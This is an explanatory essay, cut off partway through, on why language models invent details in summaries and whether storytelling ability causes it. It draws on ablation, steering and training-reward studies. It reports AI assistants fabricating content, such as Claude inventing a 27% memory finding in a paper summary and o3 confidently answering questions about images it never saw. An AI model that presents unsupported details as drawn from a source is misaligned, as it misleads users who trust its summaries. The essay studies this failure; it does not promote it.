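# Why language models that write good stories can invent details in summaries

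## What a faithful summary requires and what counts as an invented detail

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use the same assistant to write short stories and summarise reports. Sometimes a summary contains a name, figure or event that is not in the report. Researchers call this hallucination, a loose term that also covers wrong answers to factual questions and references to papers that do not exist. One explanation is that the ability to write vivid fiction, or the training behind it, carries over into summarising, where the model should add nothing. Another view is that creativity has little to do with it.

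In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written, and the summary included the false finding that poetry boosts memory by 27% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). The paper, Illingworth and Jack's *Rhyme and reason* (2018), describes poetry workshops with 26 members of two community groups and nine scientists. The researchers interpreted the poems to learn how the participants experienced environmental change. They did not measure memory, and they wrote that they were not trying to demonstrate any change in behaviour. Claude's summary also gave the wrong year for the paper, 2019.

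Whether this was an unfaithful summary depends on whether Claude had the text of the paper, which Illingworth does not mention. If it did, the summary departed from a document that the model could consult. If Illingworth typed only the title, there was no document to summarise, and Claude produced the 27% from whatever its training had retained of that paper or of other papers on poetry. That would be a failure of recall, which has different remedies. The wrong year is weak evidence of a recall failure, since the journal prints "2018" at the foot of the paper's pages, but a model can also get a date wrong when it has the text. Even a user who attached the file could not be certain that the model received it. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, points out that uploads can fail without warning, and cites OpenAI's own tests,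 in which its o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. The poetry case therefore illustrates an invented detail, but it is not evidence for or against any explanation of why summaries contain them.

Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. He remarks that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked. But a summary may mislead even people who know the original. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Kohno (2026) reports an experiment in which people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI-generated summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event accurately than those who read an accurate one.

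### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful when the source text supports every statement in it, whereas factuality is agreement with the real world, whatever the source contains. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, between hallucinations that depart from the supplied text and those that depart from verifiable facts.

Being faithful to a source is different from being true. Suppose a newspaper article gives the height of Mont Blanc as 5,800 metres, about a thousand too many. A summary that repeats the figure is faithful but false. If the summary silently corrects the height, it is true but unfaithful, because it misleads readers about what the newspaper printed. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of the second case: if a passage claims that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination,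 even though it is common knowledge. A model can make this kind of error when what it learned in training outweighs the text it has just received. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that leans towards "Tokyo" when given a passage about "Paris 2024".

A checker can judge faithfulness from the source and the summary alone, but judging factuality takes outside evidence, such as search results. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) built their study around this difference in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. In a separate round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to look for evidence that the summaries with marked words were true.

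A summary is unfaithful only if it includes a statement the source does not support, so a summary that leaves out important information is incomplete but can still be faithful. As Maynez and colleagues observe, the first sentence of any document always follows from the document, so a program that copied out first sentences would score perfectly on faithfulness and be of little use. Omission can also do real harm. Most of the AI summaries in Kohno's analysis left out the central event of the video.

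### Contradictions, invented details and benign additions

An unfaithful statement in a summary can be a contradiction, which conflicts with the source, or an invented detail, which the source neither contains nor implies. Research papers usually call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, the terms Maynez and colleagues used in their study of the BBC summaries.

One article in their study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called the politician "Nigel Goldsmith". No Nigel appears in the article, so the name is extrinsic. Another system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, the mayoralty and London, but never combines them in that way, and the researchers counted the error as intrinsic because the system had misarranged material from the source. They therefore use "intrinsic"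 a little more broadly than "contradiction", to include rearrangements that the article merely fails to confirm. Bao and colleagues use the term only for what the passage contradicts, which is one reason the counts from the two studies do not correspond.

Some invented details are true. The same article did not give the year of the election, but one system correctly added "2016". The BBC journalist who wrote the original summary had added it too. A true or reasonable addition like this is a benign addition. A reader may even welcome it, but it is still unfaithful because the source does not support it.

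Maynez and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document from what counts as an invented detail. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) includes a real example of such an inference, in which a system's summary correctly referred to three fugitives although the number "three" appeared nowhere in the source.

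A made-up example puts all of these side by side. The source has four sentences:

> A pipe burst in the basement of Whitby's public library on Monday night. The water damaged 300 novels and 100 maps. Nobody was in the building at the time. The librarian, Ruth Hale, expects the library to reopen in two weeks.

A model returns this summary:

> A burst pipe damaged 400 items at the public library in Whitby, a seaside town in North Yorkshire. Firefighters pumped out the basement overnight. Librarian Ruth Hale expects the library to reopen in two months.

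Suppose also that the library is the one in Yorkshire and that a plumber dealt with the water without help from the fire brigade.

| Words in the summary | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "400 items" | Permissible inference; faithful | 300 novels and 100 maps make 400 |
| "a seaside town in North Yorkshire" | Benign addition; unfaithful but true | The source does not locate Whitby |
| "Firefighters pumped out the basement overnight" | Invented detail; unfaithful and false | The source mentions no firefighters, and none came |
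| "two months" | Contradiction | The source has two weeks |

Someone with only the source and the summary can spot the contradiction and see that the firefighters and the seaside were added, but can't tell which addition is true. The firefighters are, if anything, the more natural guess, since fire crews do pump out basements. The summary also leaves out that the building was empty, but this omission doesn't make it unfaithful.

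Researchers disagree about whether a benign addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues held that additions are acceptable when they are factual and make for a better summary, because people draw on what they know when they summarise, and a sports report is better when its writer understands the game. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that correct additions could lead to better summaries. Human practice gives this view some support. The reference summaries in the BBC study were introductory sentences written by the articles' journalists, and 76.9% of them contained something the rest of the article did not support, about the same share as for the four systems tested (73% to 79%).

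The same study also provides the best argument for strictness. The journalists presumably knew that their additions were true, but when the systems added material from outside the article, over 90% of it was wrong. Those systems were much weaker than current models, so the figure is out of date, but readers still can't tell a true addition from a false one just by reading the summary. Even an addition that seems harmless can be wrong. There is also a Whitby in Ontario, and if the pipe had burst there, the words about North Yorkshire would have been a mistake.

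*FaithBench* is an attempt to build this disagreement into the measurement. Bao and colleagues collected 750 summaries, made by ten models from 75 short passages, and had eleven annotators mark the doubtful words in them. They concentrated on passages where automatic detectors disagreed, so the summaries were hard cases by design. Their labels were:

- questionable, for words that one reader would call a hallucination and another would not
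- benign, for a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome
- unwanted, for any other clear hallucination, which they divided into intrinsic (the passage contradicts it) and extrinsic (the passage does not support or imply it, and it is not factual either)

They counted a summary as consistent if it had none of these. Their "extrinsic" category is narrower than that of Maynez and colleagues because it excludes true additions, which they label "benign".

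The results depend heavily on how strict the definition of hallucination is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries in this set, which tied it for third best of the ten models. Including questionable hallucinations raised the share to 61%, and also including benign ones raised it to 83%, which put the model seventh. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from second place to first. A model that often adds true background does worse when benign additions count as hallucinations. The annotators found the categories between consistent and unwanted difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.75 when sorting summaries into consistent and unwanted. Agreement fell to 0.68 when benign was a separate class, and to 0.58 when questionable was.

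Some invented details are subtler because they add no new name or number. Illingworth writes that fabricated references have mostly stopped appearing in his own use, and that he now finds overclaims instead, such as a summary that presents a correlation as a cause. Even if every noun in such a sentence comes from the source, the causal link is an invented detail because the source reports only a correlation, which does not imply causation.

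### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, all called "words" here for simplicity. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the word to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next one.

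The softmax formula, for a word w with score s(w), is

p(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable words. Take the library summary at the point where it has reached "expects the library to reopen in two", and pretend that the vocabulary holds only three words, "weeks", "months" and "days", with scores of 4, 2 and 1.

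| Temperature | "weeks" | "months" | "days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, and 54.6 divided by 64.7 gives the 84.4%. Dividing the scores by a larger T brings them closer together, so unlikely words become more probable. As T approaches zero, the program picks the top word every time. This is why people associate high temperature with creativity and low temperature with accuracy, but temperature is only guaranteed to affect variety. If the model had given "months" the highest score, a low temperature would have made the error nearly certain.

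The model computes the scores from its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes the usual sequence: developers train a model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word of existing documents, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to give the actual next word a higher probability. The documents include novels and news reports, and the procedure treats sentences from both the same way. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, and in a novel the likely continuation is often made up.

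Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, such as a request followed by a good answer. It turns a program that continues documents into one that responds to requests. Preference training usually follows, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If the people choosing do not check summaries against the source, they may prefer one that contains an appealing invented detail.

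Lamba and colleagues group the causes of hallucination by whether they arise from the data, from training or during generation, and stress that these causes interact.

A language model handles a request for a ghost story and a request to summarise a hospital report with the same parameters and the same softmax, and draws each next token in the same way. Apart from settings such as temperature, the kind of text it produces is determined by the context. The context consists of the request, any documents that come with it and the words generated so far. The cue to summarise can be as short as "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which one of the early systems that Maynez and colleagues tried was given after the article. Current models have had far more training on what a request for a summary calls for, but the request still reaches them as text in the context, where it shifts the probabilities.

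The source document also makes some words more probable and others less, but it can't rule out words it doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues measure this influence by comparing the model's next-word probabilities with and without the document in the context. Where the two sets are nearly identical, the document has almost no effect on the next word, which comes instead from what the model has learned about how such texts usually go. Maynez and colleagues made a similar point about the systems of 2020: a summariser that is only weakly influenced by its source behaves more like an open-ended text generator, and so adds material.

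### Why invention suits a story and spoils a summary

Someone who asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper supplies little more than an occupation, so the writer has to invent the keeper's name, past and trouble with the lamp. Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". This deceives no one, because a story isn't presented as fact. If the keeper loses a hand in 1911, the story isn't mistaken just because no such man appears in the records.

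Readers take each sentence of a summary as if it began with "according to the document", and reading sentences this way resolves most of the cases above. "According to the article, Whitby is a seaside town in North Yorkshire" is false, because the four-sentence source doesn't say so, even though Whitby is such a town. This is why a benign addition is still unfaithful. "According to the article, the water damaged 400 items" is a fair report. The test also works for fiction. A summary of a novel can be faithful even though the people in it never lived, provided that they are the novel's people and do what they do in the novel.

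Fiction has to be consistent too, however. A character who loses a hand in chapter two cannot tie a knot with both hands in chapter nine, so a good storyteller has to keep track of what the text already contains. This takes some of the same careful reading that a summary does, and a model that excels at stories need not be careless with sources. Some requests also combine the two tasks. A user who asks for a lively summary of a dull report wants both fidelity and colour, and if the report has no colourful details, the model can only add colour by inventing them.

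There are three competing explanations for why models add details when asked for a plain summary. The first is that storytelling and fabrication use the same mechanisms inside the model, so what makes a model good at telling stories also makes it fabricate. The second is that people and reward models prefer full, specific, confident answers during training, which teaches models to supply detail whether or not the source has it. The third is that invented details come from errors in reading a long text and compressing it into a short one, and have nothing to do with creativity.

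## The view that storytelling and fabrication use the same internal machinery

According to the first explanation, a language model has a single ability to invent plausible details, which people call creativity when they have asked for a story and hallucination when they have asked for a summary. If so, the lighthouse keeper's missing hand and the firefighters at Whitby's library both appeared because the context contained no more information and the model filled the gap with something that usually goes with lighthouses or floods.

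The argument for this view starts from the fact that a model uses the same parameters for every task. To continue novels well during pretraining, a model has to learn to supply names, dates and motives that fit. A request for a summary makes such additions less probable, but it can't remove the parts of the model that produce them. If those parts stay active while the model summarises, it will sometimes invent details.

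This view holds that some parts of the model serve invention in particular, beyond the grammar and general knowledge that nearly everything a model writes needs. If so, weakening those parts should make stories duller and fabrication rarer, and strengthening them should do the reverse.

### Analogies, narrativity and a formula

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) suggested that hallucination could be a source of creativity. It cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who regards hallucination as central to the models' creativity. It also compared hallucination to Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which people at first dismissed as an error, and to Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. Neither comparison fits an invented detail very well, because Copernicus's theory was right and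 the mould Fleming noticed was real. The memory finding in Claude's summary of Illingworth's paper sounded right but was wrong.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, looked for the link in three dialogue datasets whose replies are labeled as hallucinated or truthful. They measured each reply's narrativity, or how much it resembles a story, as the probability of "story" according to a classifier trained on Reddit posts. Hallucinated replies had higher average narrativity than truthful ones in all three datasets.

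| Collection | Origin of the hallucinated replies | Narrativity, hallucinated | Narrativity, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The gap is widest in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies, and almost disappears in HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinations all came from a chat model. So the data mostly concern people who stray from the facts in conversation. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but narrativity accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Even a strong association between fabrication and narrativity would leave the cause open, because a made-up anecdote resembles a story whatever mechanism produced it.

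Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, express the view as an equation:

A + αC = κ

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its creativity and κ is its total capacity, which is fixed. The weight α is positive, and raising C by one unit lowers A by α units. Suppose κ is 1 and α is 0.5. A model with a creativity of 0.4 then has an accuracy of 0.8, and raising its creativity to 0.6 lowers its accuracy to 0.7.

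Mohsin and colleagues assume this relation rather than derive it. They also say that α reflects the task, and is low for medical advice and high for fiction. This fits poorly with the equation. A low α means that extra creativity reduces accuracy only slightly, so the trade-off would be weakest where accuracy matters most. And since κ is a model's capacity, a more capable model could be both more creative and more accurate. The equation therefore doesn't imply that the models that write the best stories will fabricate the most.

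Their argument in words is stronger. A model confined to what its training data directly support could never write anything new, so a model must give some probability to text unlike any in that data. Readers praise the result as originality in fiction but condemn it as fabrication in a factual answer. However, a faithful summary of a new document is also new text. Probably nobody had ever written that a burst pipe damaged 400 items at a library in Whitby, yet the source supports it. The argument therefore shows only that a model must be able to produce new text, not that it must be able to produce unsupported text.

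The proved results about hallucination concern gaps in knowledge. *Innovation* (2026) builds on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which shows that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities are statistically accurate, will very probably hallucinate at about the rate at which its training data are incomplete. When a model summarises a text, however, the facts it needs are in its input.

### Switching off the components that matter for stories

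In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) intervened inside two models to test whether one mechanism produces both storytelling and fabrication, because associations in finished text can't show this. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters and which anyone can download and alter.

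Such models consist of a stack of layers. For each word, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from other words in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks add the result of a further calculation on the word's own numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into scores for possible next words.

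Ablation means neutralising one of these components to see what changes. Glazer and colleagues used a form called mean ablation:

a(x) ← ā

where a(x) is what the component would add when the model processes text x, and ā is the average of what it adds over a reference collection of text. The component still makes a typical contribution, but one that no longer depends on the text at hand. This disturbs the model less than replacing the contribution with zero. The experiment went as follows:

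1. They ablated one component at a time. Each attention head counted as a component, but ablating a whole MLP block harmed the model's writing too much, so they divided each block into quarters.
2. After each ablation, the model took two story-writing tests. In Creative Short Story, it gets three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes up to five sentences that use them while avoiding the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, reflects how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next. In CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result.
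3. They ranked the components by how far creativity fell on each test, averaged the two ranks and kept the top ten for each model.
4. They ablated members of this top ten, one at a time, while the model answered questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They used 2,000 questions from each, asked for a single word or phrase, and marked an answer correct if it matched an accepted one.
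5. For comparison, they also ablated 200 components chosen at random.

Ablating several of the top ten made the models more accurate on both sets of questions, and the gains were well above the upper tail of those from random ablations. For example, Llama answered that Kate Moss plays Bubble in the sitcom *Absolutely Fabulous*, but it correctly named Jane Horrocks when one attention head in layer 11 was ablated.

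General damage is unlikely to explain the result, since it would normally lower accuracy. The ablated models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 6.501 to 6.512 in Qwen and from 6.395 to 6.414 in Llama. The answers also did not become noticeably shorter, a change that might have made exact matches easier.

Glazer and colleagues show only the components from each top ten that beat the random components. Their examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If these are the ones that passed, about half of each top ten did. That many would rarely pass by chance, since only one in twenty would be expected to if the threshold was the top 5% of random ablations. But the other half mattered just as much for stories, and ablating them did not improve accuracy by an unusual amount.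 This looks more like partial overlap than a single mechanism.

Random components are also a weak control. All nine components in the examples lie in layers 10 to 17, around the middle of both models, where a component might have large effects on many kinds of output. A stricter control would use components from the same layers that matter as much for an unrelated skill, such as translation.

The errors that ablation corrected also differ in kind. Kate Moss as Bubble is an ordinary fabrication. Qwen answered "Italy" when asked where the 2006 World Cup took place, and ablating any of three components changed this to "Germany". Italy won that tournament, so the error looks like a confusion between two facts. Asked in which decade Parliament created the New Model Army, Qwen answered "1645", and after an ablation "1640s". The original year was correct, but the question asked for a decade. Some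 of the gain in accuracy therefore has little to do with reducing fabrication.

### Steering towards and away from creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream while the model writes. To find a direction for creativity, they took 50 sets of three cue words and had each model write two stories per set. One prompt demanded an unconventional story and ruled out the obvious plot, and the other asked for a straightforward one. They averaged the residual stream over all the words of each story and subtracted:

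v = (average over creative stories) − (average over straightforward stories)

The result v is the steering vector. While the model answers a question, the program changes the residual stream h at every generated word to

h′ = h + βv

where β is the strength of the steering. A positive β pushes the model towards creativity and a negative β pushes it away. (The paper writes α for this strength, which has no connection with the α in the trade-off equation.) For each model, they chose the layer where steering had the largest and most consistent effect on surprise, layer 14 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA and surprise in the short stories.

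| β | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, while steering towards it lowered accuracy by 6.2 points in Llama and 11.2 in Qwen. Steering also had an effect outside storytelling. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, Llama's score rose from 19.29 to 28.57 when steered towards creativity and fell to 16.24 when steered away from it.

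Negative steering is better evidence than positive steering, because merely disturbing a model should not improve its answers. At a strength of +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy but its stories became no more surprising, so part of that loss may come from the disturbance itself.

Still, the vector may represent avoiding the obvious, which the creative prompt told the model to do, rather than invention. Subtracting it may therefore push the model towards the most predictable answer, which is often the right one for a trivia question. In a summary, the predictable continuation can be an invented detail, like the firefighters at Whitby, so subtracting the vector might make that detail more likely.

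Glazer and colleagues also compared this vector with one for hallucination. To find the second vector, they had each model answer 500 TriviaQA questions and calculated the average difference in the residual stream between wrong and correct answers. They measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

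As a control, they built a vector for sentiment from positive and negative film reviews. In Llama it was nearly at right angles to the creativity and hallucination vectors, with similarities of −0.07 and −0.13. In Qwen the similarities were much further from zero, at −0.46 and −0.39. Even so, sentiment doesn't explain the main result. On these figures, removing the sentiment direction from the creativity and hallucination vectors would still leave a similarity of about 0.69 between them in each model. Uncertainty is a more likely confounder, because a model probably has less evidence for its wrong answers than for its correct ones, and the words in an unconventional story are less predictable than those in a straightforward one. A control vector for text that is unusual but true would help to separate uncertainty from invention.

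### Variety, temperature and model size

Glazer and colleagues measured creativity in stories. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) instead defined it as the number of distinct correct answers a model gives to the same question, and hallucination as the share of answers that are wrong. They chose questions with at least three accepted answers, 600 from TriviaQA and 256 from Natural Questions, and sampled 50 answers to each. For example, if 30 of the 50 answers to "Name a country that borders Germany" were correct, and these named only France, Poland and Denmark, creativity would be 3 and hallucination 40%.

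A language model normally uses only the output of its last layer to choose words. He and colleagues used a technique called Layer-Skip to get answers from earlier layers as well, in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 in LLaMA 3-8B, creativity and hallucination both increased. The largest model, LLaMA 2-13B, scored highest on both, and the smallest was the most conservative.

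Under this definition, an invented answer can never count as creative, so the study compares variety with error. Both increase with temperature, as the softmax formula would lead one to expect, because some of the less probable words are right and some are wrong. Variety and error can therefore rise together without sharing any component inside the model. The comparison of model sizes is also hard to interpret, because the 13-billion-parameter model belongs to an older generation than LLaMA 3-8B.

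To find the best layer, they combined the two measures into one score:

S = ½C + ½(1 − H)

where C is creativity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and H is the share of wrong answers. Layer 4 did best or nearly best in the smallest and largest models, layer 8 in LLaMA 2-7B and layer 30 in LLaMA 3-8B. Since 1 − H is simply accuracy, S is half of A + C, the left-hand side of the trade-off equation with α set to 1. If the equation held with that weight and the same capacity at every layer, all the layers of a model would tie. They did not, so at some layers a model can gain in variety without losing as much accuracy, or the reverse.

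### From wrong answers to unfaithful summaries

The best evidence for shared machinery is that ablation and negative steering made models more accurate, but the improvement was in factuality, not faithfulness to a source. Glazer and colleagues asked the models questions without giving them a document, so a wrong answer was a failure to recall something from training.

Improving a model's recall could even make its summaries less faithful. A model that more readily recalls the true height of Mont Blanc, for instance, may be more likely to correct a newspaper's wrong figure. Other invented details have no stored fact behind them. A model could not have learned in training whether firefighters came to a particular library on a particular night, so it would have to leave them out because the source doesn't mention them.

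Glazer and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer or subtler errors, or to larger models. The two models they studied date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Larger models might divide the work among their components differently, and more training on summaries might teach a model to suppress storytelling when it has a document to follow.

The missing experiment would repeat their interventions while the models summarise. Each model would summarise several hundred documents, first intact, then with each of its top ten story components ablated, and then with negative steering. Annotators who did not know which version they were reading would mark invented details, benign additions and contradictions separately. They would also record omissions and length, because a short summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong. Some documents should contain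 deliberate errors like the one about Mont Blanc, to show whether the model follows the text or its training. The controls would be random components, and components in the same layers as the story components but important for an unrelated skill.

If storytelling and fabrication share machinery, ablating the story components should reduce invented details more than other errors, and more than the control ablations do. If contradictions fell equally, that would suggest the models had become better at using the source in general. Ablation might also make invented details more common if it weakened the careful reading that stories and summaries both need.

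### Creativity without factual error

In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown objects that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong. A novelist who invents murders can still give the police an accurate account of a real one. Bown, who studies creative uses of computers at the University of New South Wales, describes human creativity as a search that combines generating ideas with evaluating them. When brainstorming, people put off judgement and produce as many ideas as they can, but someone sorts through them later. He argues that a language model is a powerful generator and can offer useful criticism, but that the user still has to do the final evaluation.

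*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, similarly holds that a model that never hallucinated could still be creative, though rather predictable.

Bown criticises the shared-machinery view but accepts part of it, suggesting that everything GPT produces is a hallucination in the sense that the model never checks its words against the world. A supporter of the view can agree, and can add that human novelists show only that some minds keep invention and reporting apart. That doesn't settle whether Llama and Qwen do, and the ablations suggest that they don't do so completely.

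But the example of people counts against the stronger claim that any creative system must fabricate. Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off a structural property of current models, yet they propose designs that would separate creative from factual work, such as by routing the two kinds of request through different parts of the model. The trade-off may already be weaker than they suggest, since Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) that three methods of reducing hallucination differed in their effects on creativity.

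Most of what models make up isn't very creative, which is another difficulty for the view. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models invent new scientific concepts in three technical fields, producing 32,400 outputs. They classified these by novelty and by how far existing knowledge could verify them, based partly on 1,080 human judgements. Only 4.7% qualified as creative synthesis, which they distinguish from groundless fabrication. If hallucination were simply misplaced creativity, one might expect a higher share when the task calls for invention.

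Yan and colleagues emphasise instead that the share was not negligible and that it persisted across models, fields and ways of generating the text. Supporters of shared machinery could also point out that one process can produce results of very uneven quality. Most ideas from a brainstorming session are poor, but that does not mean the good ones came from a different part of the brain. The 4.7% figure does show that fabricating is not enough to be creative, so a model that learned to evaluate what it generates might fabricate much less and lose little of its creativity.

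Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge this view most directly. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, they gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. Some prompts asked for a story based on a sheet of facts and a list of permitted characters, and left the model free to invent dialogue, sensory detail and small actions. In one successful story, a character called Priya finds her way out of a building by feeling the raised cracks in its marble floor. The sheet mentions the cracks and her sense of touch, and the model invented the escape. In a less successful story, a character uses the weight of some coins to work out which spice stall they came from, but nothing on the sheet supports that inference.

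Models that scored higher on this kind of story tended to add fewer unsupported details. The correlation was −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Of the 23 statistically significant correlations between types of imagination and types of hallucination in the study, 22 were negative. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination does not derive from hallucination and even works against it.

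The scoring favours that conclusion, because a story has to keep to the fact sheet to score highly for imagination. When people rated the responses instead, the overall correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. Controlling for a measure of the models' general ability reduced the automatic figure to −0.09, although each of the 22 negative correlations remained after the same control.

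A strong model could write better stories than a weak one and also invent less, even if steering either model towards creativity made it less accurate. Similarly, professional drivers may be both faster and safer than learners, yet any one of them becomes less safe by speeding up. The trade-off within each model would therefore be no reason to pick the worse storyteller when choosing between two models to summarise a report.

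## The view that training rewards teach models to add detail

According to the second explanation, models add details to summaries because their training rewarded text that is specific, vivid and apparently complete. The reward can be a score from people, a reward model or a test, or it can be the effect of imitation, since training raises the probability of whatever the examples contain. A model that has learned to put a place and a date in a good answer will tend to put them in a summary too, even if the source has neither. On this view, the model mentions firefighters at Whitby's library because sentences with such details usually earned high marks in training, and the same training made it good at writing stories.

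If this view is right, two models with the same pretraining could add very different amounts of detail, and a developer could change the amount by changing what training rewards. The view is that training rewards unsupported detail, and that models which learn to add detail in tasks where it is welcome also add it to summaries. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim but much less for the second.

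### Imitating writers who know more

A model can learn to add details from training summaries that already contain them. Maynez and colleagues took their 500 BBC articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 articles, each paired with its journalist's introductory sentence as the summary. About 204,000 of these pairs are used for training. Journalists write the introductory sentence to open the article, not to summarise it, so it often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Of the 500 introductory sentences, 76.9% were unfaithful, mostly because of such facts. Extrinsic additions appeared in 73.1% of the sentences and intrinsic errors in only 7.4%.

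Training raises the probability of each word in the journalist's sentence, given the article, without checking whether the article supports that word. The sentence about Zac Goldsmith includes "2016", so the probability of "2016" goes up even though the year isn't in the article.

The model can learn what kinds of facts the journalists tend to include, but not everything they knew. Suppose that 1,000 training articles omit the year of an event, and that 600 of their summaries supply it. A model that matches these examples will put a year in about 60% of its summaries of such articles, even when it knows nothing about the event and has to guess the year.

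The study's results largely fit this account. Depending on the system, 63.3% to 71.5% of the generated summaries had extrinsic additions, close to the 73.1% of the journalists' summaries that had them. But flawed examples can't be the whole cause, because two systems with the same basic design, trained on the same XSum summaries, differed in how often they were faithful. The one that started from pretrained parameters produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the one that started from random parameters.

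An experiment in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the problem is not limited to XSum, and that developers may not be able to fix it just by choosing more careful training examples. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write short biographies, and used an automatic method called FActScore to split each biography into single facts and check them. The model got 39.1% of its facts right on its own, and 55.4% when a search program supplied relevant documents. They then trained the model on the biographies written with those documents, expecting it to become more accurate.

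| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Imitating biographies it wrote unaided | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Imitating biographies it wrote with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| Learning to prefer biographies written with documents to unaided ones | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

Training the model to imitate the more accurate biographies made it slightly less accurate than training it to imitate its own, and training it to prefer the more accurate ones made it far less accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the better biographies that the model did not know. The model had learned to write like a well-informed author, but at test time it no longer had the documents containing the information.

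A model that learns from XSum is in the same position, because it is given the article but not what else the journalist knew. The journalist's additions were presumably true, but they can still teach the model to state things it has no basis for.

### How a slight preference for detail becomes a habit

Preference training can encourage additions even if nobody wants them. A common way to build a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

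P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

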